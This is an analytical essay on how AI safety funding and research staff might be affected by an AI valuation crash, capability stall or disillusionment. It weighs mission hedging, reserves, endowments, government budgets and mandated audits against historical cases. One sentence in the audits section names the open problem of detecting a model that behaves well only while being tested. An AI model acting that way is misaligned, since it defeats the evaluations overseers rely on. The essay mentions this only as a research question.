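David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, publicly argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group. The field remains somewhat insular. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area still live with, work with and date one another, and critics think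 this lets weak ideas go unchallenged.

MIRI is not a true case of abeyance, though, because there was no earlier wave of AI safety for it to preserve. It shows that a few people can develop an argument for more than a decade on very little money, but not that a field of more than a thousand people could shrink to that size and keep its knowledge. MIRI's early researchers needed little more than paper and whiteboards, and their arguments survived in essays that anyone could read, but much of what today's model testers know is practical skill that fades without use.

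### Losses during booms

Researchers also leave nonprofits and universities when money is plentiful, because AI companies can pay more than either. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which had about five people, closed in 2024 after he moved to Anthropic. Both still work on safety, but others have moved further from it. Two early graduates of MATS described themselves as working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of development that gives a model most of its abilities, although one of them also listed alignment.

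A researcher who joins a company's safety team may have less freedom there. Transformer reports that from about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind began to sell products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process involving policy, communications and legal staff, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. Some company researchers eventually leave over safety, as in the resignations of September 2026.

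When senior researchers move to companies, training suffers most. The fellowships have plenty of applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them, and nonprofits hire very selectively because they have nobody to manage beginners. Each departure makes this shortage worse. A field can therefore end a boom with far more people than it had at the start but too few who could rebuild it.

### Who would leave in each kind of downturn

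Nobody has measured how these groups respond to a slump, so the table below contains predictions from the evidence above.

| | Valuation crash | Capability stall | Disillusionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Most leave, because fellowships and first jobs disappear | Many choose other subjects | Fewer apply, and AI companies attract those who do |
| Senior researchers | Most stay, with fewer outside offers | Some leave because the problem seems less urgent | Most stay if they still have funding |
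| Company staff | Depends on the company's finances | Many move to product work | Teams without a product role close |
| Policy staff | Nonprofit staff lose grants, officials mostly stay | Many move to other issues | Most likely to leave |

Newcomers are at risk in all three, and I would expect them to be the largest group of losses in a valuation crash.

They have the least savings, the shortest contracts and nobody obliged to keep them, much like the students and postdocs in the biomedical study. They also already far outnumber the permanent jobs.

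A valuation crash might at least help nonprofits keep senior researchers, even at lower pay than during the boom. AI companies would have less money for hiring, and the shares that had made their offers so attractive would be worth much less. Disillusionment without a crash would be worse for retention, because companies could still pay well while donors lost interest in the danger.

Policy staff depend most on political interest. Technical researchers can continue a project that the government ignores, but someone who drafts AI legislation has little to do if no legislator will sponsor it. Policy staff can also change fields easily, because knowing how a parliament or an agency works is useful in energy or health policy too. Officials in bodies such as the EU's AI Office are an exception. They have legal duties regardless of public opinion, and would probably stay until a government changed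 the law or cut their budget.

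## Whether less safety funding would matter if AI slowed

A smaller field would do less safety research, but the world might also need less of it if AI stopped improving. One forecaster who works on AI governance wrote in 2023 that they would probably lose their job in an AI winter, since there would be little left to govern, but that they would still be relieved because people were so unprepared for powerful AI. On this view, safety funding can fall in a slump without much harm because the danger falls too.

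Others think safety funding would still matter. Some of them argue that a slowdown would be the best time for patient research. Others see a crash as a chance to restrict AI companies while they are weak, which would make money for campaigning more valuable. Each argument holds only for some kinds of downturn.

### Mission hedging

The case for letting safety funding rise and fall with AI comes from investment theory. Some foundations sell shares in companies whose business they oppose on principle, and others ignore the conflict. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Roth Tran (2015) showed that a foundation can sometimes do more good by buying extra shares in such companies, a strategy she called mission hedging. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer could hold tobacco shares. If smoking increased, the shares would gain value when the charity needed more money.

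In her model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both share prices and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends everything it has left on reducing the harm. Moving a little money from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the good it can expect to do, per dollar of endowment, by

Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E[*U*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ],

where *r* is an asset's return and *U* is the good that one more dollar would do. The second term is the ordinary difference in average returns. The first is positive if *j* does better than *k* in the situations where an extra dollar does the most good. If it is large enough, the foundation should accept a lower average return.

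The same formula can lead to the opposite recommendation. A foundation that pays for job training needs the most money during a recession, so it should avoid shares that fall during recessions. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to risks from AI and illustrated it with climate change. In the example, a foundation with $1 million can hold either a diversified portfolio that earns $50,000 in any climate or fossil fuel shares that earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Mild and severe warming are equally likely. Hillebrandt assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. The fossil fuel shares earn $15,000 less on average, but the foundation can expect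 to buy 3,050 years of healthy life with them, compared with 2,750 with the diversified portfolio.

If a donor held AI shares for this reason and had less to give during a stall, the strategy would be working as intended.

Hillebrandt adds that the investment must not itself help the company do harm. Buying existing shares on a stock exchange probably doesn't, because another investor would otherwise have owned them. Funding a start-up may, because the company might not have raised the money elsewhere. By that test, buying Anthropic shares from another investor today is easier to defend as a hedge than joining its first large funding round in 2021.

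### A model with two futures

A simple model shows what the argument for mission hedging depends on. AI will move either fast, with probability *p*, or slowly. The donor will have *m*₁ to give if it is fast and *m*₂ if it is slow, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ measure how useful safety spending is in each future. Suppose that four times the money does only twice as much good. The donor then wants to maximize

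*p* × *u*₁ × √*m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *u*₂ × √*m*₂.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and compare three donors who each give $100 million on average. The first gives $100 million in either case. The second holds AI shares, and gives $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. The third holds investments that gain when AI disappoints, and gives $50 million if progress is fast and $150 million if it is slow. The table shows how much good each donor can expect to do, in arbitrary units.

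| Donor | Money three times as useful if AI is fast (*u*₁ = 3, *u*₂ = 1) | Equally useful (both 2) | Money three times as useful if AI is slow (*u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Steady giving | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Investments that gain when AI disappoints | 16.7 | 19.3 | 21.9 |

The donor with AI shares does best in the first column and worst in the last, though the columns differ only in when money is useful. If money is equally useful in both futures, steady giving does best, because each extra dollar does less good as a budget grows.

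A wrong guess also loses more than a right one gains. Compared with steady giving, AI shares add 1.9 units in the first column and lose 3.3 in the last. A donor considering only those two possibilities would have to be at least 63 percent sure of the first to prefer AI shares.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* explains that a donor gains by having more money in the future where each dollar does the most good, which may not be the most dangerous one. If AI advanced so fast that no research could finish in time, extra money would do little, however great the danger. The donor should then keep more for a future where AI advances slowly, which would make a fairly safe world safer and a dangerous one slightly worse. The essay calls this mission leveraging because it widens the gap between good and bad outcomes.

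### When a dollar of safety research does most good

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay using data up to 2022, compares alignment research to drawing ideas from an urn, with the most promising ones coming out first. If powerful AI is near, researchers will have time for only a few draws, so one more is likely to produce a good idea. If it is decades away, someone else would probably have found the same idea later. Both reasons make money more useful when AI progresses quickly.

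Later research may also have better tools. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against AI companies stopping on their own while their rivals continue, describes a plan for a world that cannot agree on a global pause. The leading companies would stop for as long as their lead allowed, perhaps two months or six, and use nearly superintelligent AI systems to help with alignment research. If this worked, money saved until then might buy far more research than it would today. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and prefers a global pause where one is possible.

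However, people need time to spend money well. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the field's new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. This shortage affects more than one donor because, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. An extra $10 million might therefore sit unspent for part of a boom, while in a slump it could pay experienced researchers whom AI companies were no longer trying to hire.

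Hillebrandt suggests that the usefulness of money may follow an upside-down U, rising as a problem gets worse and then falling once it is too late to act. Nobody knows where AI safety is on such a curve. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* mostly assumes that money becomes steadily more useful as AI speeds up, but its author admits more or less making up that relationship. In another version of the model, where a donor's wealth keeps growing until AGI arrives, mission hedging was not the better choice under any reasonable set of numbers.

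The answer probably depends on the kind of work. If powerful AI is two years away, a grant for testing next year's models could matter a great deal, while a grant to train a doctoral student could matter very little. In a long stall, the reverse would be true. So even donors who are right to spend less during a stall could do harm if they cut training first, as the biomedical evidence on funding gaps suggests they would.

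### The years that a stall would add

Some people think a slowdown is the best time for safety research because it gives researchers longer to find answers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from capability research to safety research increases the amount of safety work and gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. It also leaves the world exposed for longer to the hazards of each level of AI.

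Extra safety work matters more than extra delay in Gan's main results. Taking computing power only from customers and using it for safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Under the same limit on customers' losses, no tested plan that also slowed capability research improved on that by more than one percentage point. Slowing capability research uses up part of that limit, so this result doesn't show that delay is useless. But the benefit of delay in the model comes from what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If a stall put them all out of work, the world would be exposed to the risk for longer without gaining that knowledge.

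A partial loss is less serious. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers has three years before dangerous AI arrives, which gives it 3,000 researcher-years of work. If a stall adds six years but immediately halves the field, the remaining 500 people would have nine years and do 4,500 researcher-years of work, 50% more than before. The stall would reduce the total only if the field lost more than two thirds of its members. If half of them left and there was no stall, the rest would do only 1,500 researcher-years.

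This arithmetic overstates the value of a stall because it counts every year as equally useful, and researchers cannot study the failures of models that nobody has built yet. The researchers who remained might also be too few to train newcomers when progress resumed, which could happen suddenly. Companies were already competing to hire neural network specialists in 2014, two years after AlexNet, while a doctorate takes about five years. A donor could therefore reasonably cut total spending in a stall, provided enough experienced teams survived to train newcomers.

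The extra years would also be worth less if nobody believed the researchers' warnings any more. Alexander prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades, in which researchers would work on alignment or on making people more intelligent. Governments would agree to such a pause because they accepted the danger, whereas an accidental stall might convince them that there had never been any danger. Technical researchers could still publish results for others to use later, as Weld and Etzioni did in 1994, but someone trying to negotiate a treaty would need governments to be interested at the time.

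If people became disillusioned with AI but its progress did not stall, safety researchers would have no extra years to work. Neither mission hedging nor the prospect of more time would then justify a fall in safety funding.

### A crash as an opening for regulation

In April 2025 a campaigner argued on an effective altruism forum that people worried about AI were unprepared for a market crash, and that preparing for one was their best chance of restricting the industry. In a crash, AI companies would be short of money and their executives distracted. Journalists would turn against the companies, and the public would be angry about the waste as well as the harm. In an earlier post the campaigner had listed measures that might then pass, including limits on computing power, bans on scraping data, and stronger product liability. Environmentalists, artists, workers and opponents of deepfakes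 had their own reasons to support these measures.

The campaigner preferred this to waiting for a small AI disaster to alarm people, because nobody knows when one might come and AI capable of causing one would already be dangerous. The campaigner also argued that most safety specialists had taken positions inside institutions, where they gave advice that assumed AI would improve rapidly. That advice would carry little weight after a crash, the campaigner said, so donors should fund organizers outside AI safety.

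One objection is that a crash would reduce the urgency of regulation as well as the opposition to it. The earlier post accepts part of this and predicts that rules aimed specifically at AGI would become harder to pass because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. Lawmakers may also respond to the harm they have just seen. After the dot-com crash and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. The act addressed the recent harm to investors but not the harms the internet might cause later. An AI crash could similarly lead to strict rules on how AI companies report revenue but none on how they test models.

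The companies might not be weak either. One reader replied that the American government would probably support them because of competition with China. The campaigner disagreed, but would reconsider if the government spent on the scale of the CHIPS Act, the $280 billion law of 2022 that subsidized chip factories. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions the possibility that the government instead shuts Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. Either intervention would leave the state with a larger stake in the industry.

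This argument is most convincing for a valuation crash, when companies would have less to spend on lobbying and the public would have a new grievance. Restrictions passed during a capability stall would be less urgent, but could still be in force when progress resumed. Disillusionment alone would offer the least opportunity for new restrictions, since the companies would keep their money while voters lost interest. But public anger does not always depend on belief in AGI, as the fights over data centers show.

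If the opening exists, it would be short. Campaigners would have to be ready within months of a crash, just after donors with AI shares had lost much of their wealth. Even a one-year drop in funding would then matter.

### Falling share prices while AI keeps improving

The argument that safety funding can safely follow the market is weakest if valuations crash while AI is still advancing rapidly. Private grants could fall by more than half, as in the worked example of a crash, while the danger kept growing. There could be more incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face and fewer independent groups like Redwood able to investigate them.

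Mission hedging fails here because it relies on AI shares rising and falling with AI progress, which they do only weakly. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimated that a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From 2008 to 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies across industries, had a correlation almost as high, at 0.15.

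The two-future model assumed that the donor with AI shares would always be rich if AI was fast. If the correlation between wealth and AI speed were 0.3, the two would match only 65 percent of the time. The donor's expected result in the most favourable column would fall from 21.9 units to 20.1, compared with 20.0 for steady giving. Almost all of the benefit would disappear, even though money would still be three times as useful when AI is fast.

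Those correlations come from a time when investors could hardly buy shares in companies that worked only on AI. Anthropic's shares may be a better hedge, but they can still fall because a competitor has released a better model or because investors paid too much. AI shares fell in October 2026 even though METR's data showed research speeding up.

Some people doubt that capabilities could keep rising for long after a crash. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on only two forces, better chips in the long run and growing investment in the short run, and that investment depends on market sentiment. It adds that lost momentum would be hard to regain, so even a deliberate pause would probably turn into an AI winter. If this is right, a valuation crash would soon stall capabilities, and the danger would fall as funding did.

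Safety funding could still fall before AI progress slows, and the delay could matter a great deal. Companies would keep the chips they had already bought, just as people kept using the cables that telecommunications companies had laid before the dot-com crash. Several companies also have enough cash or other income to continue for years, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress depends on more than chips and investment. Even if progress continued for only two or three years after safety funding fell, AI could become most dangerous in those years.

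### How likely a downturn is

Published estimates concern different events over different periods, so nobody should average them.

| Date of estimate | Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yearly global investment in AI falls by at least half by 2030 | 5% | One forecaster's judgement |
| 2024 | Nvidia loses more than half its value within a year | about 15% | Prices of insurance against a fall |
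| October 2026 | Valuations or revenues of the leading AI companies fall by about 80% within two years | 10%, "higher if anything" | An answer from Claude and a commenter's instinct |

The 2023 forecaster reviewed the reasons to expect an AI winter and found them weak. Chips were still improving, larger models kept getting better, and ChatGPT had attracted 100 million users in two months. The forecaster blamed earlier winters mainly on poor results, and expected products like ChatGPT to make a profit within a year or two. The models have kept improving, as predicted. Profits have taken longer, but investors have so far covered the losses.

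The Nvidia figure has the advantage of coming from people with money at stake. But traders usually pay extra for protection against a crash, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses, so the true probability was probably lower than 15 percent.

The October 2026 figure has the weakest basis. Chen, who co-founded the funder Manifund, wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and asked roughly five people to comment. One thought the chance of a crash was "not that low" and reported that Claude had put it at 10 percent, which if anything seemed low to the commenter. Another pointed out that AI systems had become so good at forecasting that someone could ask them for a proper forecast. Chen published the exchange in late November, after Anthropic listed its shares, but measured the 80 percent fall from mid-October values.

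A 10 percent chance over two years is about 5 percent a year, while the 2023 forecast is less than 1 percent a year. The two estimates are compatible because an 80 percent fall in share prices would not necessarily halve the money that companies invest in AI. Nvidia's share price slumped in 2022, for example, without starting an AI winter.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that the field's exposure to a crash might be fine, because funding would be "worth much less in that world". That would be plausible if the crash followed a capability stall. Another commenter reported that Anthropic employees expected an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy, in which case donors without AI shares would lose money too. None of these estimates covers the hardest case, in which valuations crash while capabilities keep rising. That case cannot be more likely than a valuation crash, so anyone who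 accepts the 10 percent figure should put its chance over the next two years below 10 percent.

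## Ways to keep safety research going through a downturn

Preparations for a downturn differ mainly in the kind of downturn they protect against. Cash reserves can keep a research group running through a fall in share prices, but they will run out if donors lose interest for ten years. A law requiring AI companies to pay for audits would keep some safety staff employed even if donors lost interest, though it may not fund research. Fuel cell research lasted best where people had used the boom to set up stable institutions. Most options for AI safety are also easier to arrange while money is plentiful.

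### Reserves and multi-year grants

A cash reserve lets an organization keep paying staff after its income falls. It gives managers time to look for other funders before they dismiss anyone, and it can stop people from leaving out of worry. The American biomedical study suggested that people decide whether to leave before they know if the money will come, and staff who know they will be paid for another year have less reason to decide early.

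Money held in reserve can't fund research in the meantime, and some donors object to that. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an online discussion of how new AI wealth might affect charities, one donor says they would be "furious" to find a charity investing donations to spend years later, since donors can do that themselves. A charity can mostly avoid this dispute by telling donors how large a reserve it keeps and when it would use it.

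Another participant pointed out that the FTX bankruptcy put past grants at risk, especially if grantees had not yet spent them. A reserve is therefore least safe when it comes from a donor who may go bankrupt, because a donor whose shares merely lose value usually cannot ask for a grant back.

Multi-year grants shift the job of saving from the charity to the donor. If a donor unconditionally promises three years' funding and sets the cash aside, a crash in the first year does not affect the charity until the fourth. The donor can no longer stop funding a project that is going badly, but fewer grants come up for renewal. This matters because few people do this work. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants.

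The evidence for flexible, multi-year grants comes mostly from grantees, who have an obvious reason to praise generous terms. When the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, stopped funding work on nuclear risk, its grantees told evaluators that this kind of support had been invaluable, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that his organization could plan because it did not have to reapply every year.

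Reserves and multi-year grants work well against a valuation crash that lasts two or three years, but they merely delay the damage if donors no longer believe AI is dangerous when the grants come up for renewal.

### Endowments and selling AI shares early

An endowment can last much longer, because its owner invests a large sum and spends only about 5 percent of it a year. At that rate, the field would need $10 billion to pay for $500 million of safety research a year, which is a little over a quarter of what Manifund expects private funders to give in 2026. That $10 billion is less than a tenth of what the pledges of Anthropic's founders were worth in November.

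An endowment protects AI safety research better if a research institute owns it or if its terms restrict it to AI safety. A rich foundation can still stop funding a subject, as MacArthur did when it left the nuclear field despite having billions of dollars of its own.

Endowments lose value in a market crash too, but trustees can spend a larger share of them when other funding disappears. Cummings (2026), in *Major Foundations Pledge Hundreds of Millions More to Counter Federal Cuts*, reports that the MacArthur Foundation did this when the American government cut grants to nonprofits. The foundation raised its payout from a target of 5.25 percent of its assets to at least 6 percent for 2025 and 2026, adding at least $150 million in giving.

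Donors who own AI shares could sell some of them before a crash. Suppose a donor has set aside $100 million of AI shares for safety research, sells half of them, and keeps the cash. If the shares then fall by 80 percent, the donor has $60 million left instead of $20 million. If they double, the donor has $150 million instead of $200 million.

Assume again that four times the money does twice as much good, and that money is equally useful in both cases. If these are the only two outcomes, selling half is better whenever the chance of the crash is above 37 percent. At 37 percent, AI shares would still gain about a third on average, so a donor needs to expect very high returns to justify keeping all of them. The exception is a donor who holds AI shares as a mission hedge.

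Selling shares protects only against a valuation crash, and many of the people with the most to sell cannot do so yet because of the usual lockup after Anthropic's listing.

### If there is little time left

The main objection to saving is that powerful AI may arrive before anyone spends the money. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates earlier in their latest update, which followed METR's report on Anthropic. They thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a grant in 2030 may come too late to affect anything, and an endowment set up today would have spent only about 15 percent of its money by then.

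Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the outcome will be settled within three years, making money useless by then. To be worth saving, a dollar would have to do at least twice as much good in three years, if money is still useful, as it would today. If a crash had cut private funding to 46 percent of its old level, as in the earlier example, each extra dollar would be only about 1.5 times as useful, under the same assumption about diminishing returns. On these numbers, even a donor who was certain of a crash should spend now, and one who thought a crash unlikely would have even less reason to wait.

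The calculation leaves out two things that favour saving. It assumes that a donor could undo any loss by spending the same amount later, but a team that has broken up may take years to rebuild. It also assumes that donors could spend everything well today, which is doubtful given the shortage of grantmakers. These points justify a reserve of six months or a year, which delays little research. They are a weaker argument for endowments, which do most of their spending decades later, so someone who is fairly sure that powerful AI is near should give endowments a low priority.

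### How nuclear risk research lost its largest funder

Research on nuclear risk, like AI safety research, is motivated by a warning, and its history shows what happens when a field depends on a few funders. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work, with about $15 million, roughly a third, coming from the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation put its own share at around 45 percent.

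The share is uncertain because the total varied so much. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites database totals that fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Such databases often lack grants from the latest years, so late reporting may explain part of the fall.

In February 2021, a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, MacArthur told its grantees that it would leave the nuclear field. In 2015 it had set a goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Its board decided that "there was no longer a line of sight" to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The board acknowledged that grantees had achieved a good deal, and it did not think the danger had passed.

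The foundation's exit was gentler than a crash. Inside Philanthropy reports that it gave grantees three years to prepare and spent $30 million on a closing programme over that time. That is about $10 million a year, or two thirds of its usual giving.

Other funders replaced only part of the money. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, to give around $10 million a year, leaving a gap of about $5 million after 2023. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York started a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. Axios reported in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that the money would cover two years. That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of MacArthur's former yearly spending. Axios also expected most grants to be at least $500,000. In January 2026 the consortium awarded eight grants of $300,000 to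 $450,000, totaling just under $3 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

The consortium has a sensible design. Its members read the same proposals and can match one another's grants, but each decides alone what to fund. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, hope this will attract new donors. Both work for PAX sapiens or one of its programmes, so they have an interest in its success.

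The nuclear field used to depend on one larger foundation and now depends on Carnegie, its largest private funder according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). Carnegie has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983, an average of roughly $4 million a year. In September 2025 it made what it called a "final grant for core support" to the nuclear program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the field's best-known organizations (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, 2025).

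Interviews suggest a smaller loss of staff than the "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" Toma had predicted, though they don't provide a count of jobs. MacArthur's evaluators followed ten organizations that the foundation regarded as anchors of the field. Nearly half found some replacement money before the programme ended, but most still worried about whether they could continue as before. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor funding and working conditions. Gaps in biomedical funding also hurt newcomers most.

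A small organization can survive the loss of a large grant. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, told supporters that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was losing a grant of $335,000 a year, 28 percent of its budget of around $1.2 million. He asked individual donors to help fill the gap. Three years later he called the center "very stable", and in November 2026 it was still publishing and training interns.

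Nuclear funding had been shrinking long before MacArthur left. Persbo and Seyle cite a count showing that 75 foundations gave grants for international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The end of the Cold War explains only part of this decline, because the number had already fallen by 20 by 1988. Afterwards, many analysts doubted that private money had made much difference, and AI safety researchers would face the same doubt after a quiet decade.

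AI safety is more exposed than the nuclear field was. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of AI safety's private funding, and a crash would not come with three years' notice. More funders would help only if they would not all leave for the same reason. A foundation that holds no AI shares could keep giving if AI valuations crashed, and a funder that cares about cybersecurity or consumer protection could keep giving if people lost interest in catastrophic risk.

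Participants in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that charities disclose how much of their income comes from people with large stakes in AI and set a limit on it. A limit reduces charities' income during the boom and requires managers to spend more time on applications. Government grants cannot easily replace the lost income. In 2025 American agencies paused or took back grants that nonprofits had considered secure, and many organizations froze hiring or laid off staff, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Year of Funding Whiplash Reshaped the Nonprofit Work Force* (2026).

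### Government budgets

A government institute depends on political support for its budget, so it does not lose that budget because share prices fall. The longer each budget lasts, the less often the institute has to win that support again.

Britain's science ministry gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation of 2 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget. The ministry also says the figures are a guide and that it may move money away from programmes that disappoint it. Still, a plan of this length would outlast the first years of most slumps.

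The American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, has to ask Congress for money every year. Members of Congress seeking more money for it wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that it received $10 million in the last budget. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and reported that the administration wanted to raise it to $28 million for 2027. The same request would cut the budget of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 28 percent, not counting projects that members of Congress had added.

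The center is popular for now, but partly for reasons that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. According to the request, the extra money would pay for tests of chemical, biological and cyber threats, but it would also promote American AI abroad and help the country dominate its competitors. The last two aims could protect the budget if politicians stopped worrying about the danger, but it would still be at risk if they lost interest in AI altogether.

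In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would make the center more permanent by establishing it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A bipartisan draft would authorize $100 million a year until 2029 (Tech Jack Solutions, *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*). Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

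A secure budget does not make an institute independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November 2026 the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Panic and neglect

Pandemic preparedness, with its cycle of panic and neglect, shows how governments fund protection against a danger that appears only occasionally. The US Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for outbreaks and other emergencies, has a budget that covers both Ebola and COVID-19.

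| Fiscal year | Regular budget (millions) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $515 | Three years after the anthrax attacks |
| 2014 | $255 | Ebola spreads in West Africa |
| 2017 | $255 | The outbreak is over |
| 2020 | $276 | COVID-19 arrives |
| 2023 | $305 | The American health emergency ends |

The program's regular budget halved between 2004 and 2014, even though Hurricane Katrina and the 2009 swine flu pandemic both struck in those years. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion of emergency money for Ebola, some of it for hospitals, but left the program's yearly budget unchanged. Even after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, the program had well under half the buying power it had in 2004.

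In this case, the government provided emergency money during the panic but neglected the regular budget. After a serious AI incident, governments might likewise spend a great deal on the response without paying for more research in later years. Safety advocates who got a hearing then would do better to ask for a modest permanent budget than for a large single payment. However, this is one program in one country, and hospitals also use its money to prepare for hurricanes and shootings.

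### A fixed share of the technology's budget

The Human Genome Project protected its ethics research from this cycle by reserving part of its budget for it. James Watson, who led the American project at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that some of its money would go to studying the ethical and social effects of genetics. The share began at about 3 percent, and in 1993 Congress required the genome center to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on this work. Ethics researchers no longer had to persuade anyone each year that genetics was dangerous, and their programme continued after the project finished in 2003.

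The arrangement tied the ethics budget to enthusiasm for genetics, so the ethics programme grew automatically while Congress gave more to genome research and would have shrunk automatically in a slump. The researchers also depended on the agency whose work they were examining. Critics complained that they produced many studies but had no clear way to influence policy.

Reserving a fixed share of a larger budget for AI safety would help most if people still believed in AI's benefits but had stopped worrying about its dangers. It would do little in a valuation crash or a capability stall, because the larger budget would probably fall. Setting a minimum dollar amount, and using the percentage only when it yields more, would fix part of this problem.

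A legal requirement would also be harder to abandon than a promise such as OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to a team it disbanded within a year. Britain already has something similar to a fixed share, but no law requires it. The £240 million planned for the AI Security Institute is part of a £2 billion budget for promoting and adopting AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is 12 percent of the budget. A government that gave up on the wider plan might reconsider the institute too.

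### Audits that the law requires

Laws can create paid safety work that doesn't depend on grants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

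A company has to obey these laws whether or not its executives, investors or the public are worried. Someone must write the framework, run the tests behind it and check that the company does what it promised. Demand for this work should survive disillusionment, and also a valuation crash, as long as the companies keep operating and earning enough revenue for the laws to apply to them.

Audits may support few jobs, though. Suppose ten developers each pay $2 million a year for audits. At $300,000 per auditor, including overheads, that $20 million would employ about 65 people, compared with the roughly 1,100 who worked in AI safety in 2025. The dollar figures are guesses, but audits would have to be far more expensive or far more widespread to replace the private grants that a crash could remove.

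Audit fees also pay mostly for compliance work. An auditor checks a company against known standards and has little reason to spend months on a question that may have no answer, such as how to detect a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. Similarly, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave accountants steady work checking companies' internal financial controls without turning accounting firms into research institutes.

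Audits could support some safety research. Auditors need tests that work, and a law could require them to use the best available methods, which would give someone a reason to pay for better ones. Firms with regular audit income could also employ people who would otherwise leave the field and lose their skills. But the best-known evaluators may not want the work. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it assesses and would have to change that policy to earn money from audits. Auditors who depend on fees from AI companies would also have a conflict of interest.

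Congress could remove this demand before it develops. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development. If such a bill passed in 2027, the Illinois audits might not begin on time, so laws protect against changes in public mood only until legislators change them.

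### University posts, research topics and forecasts

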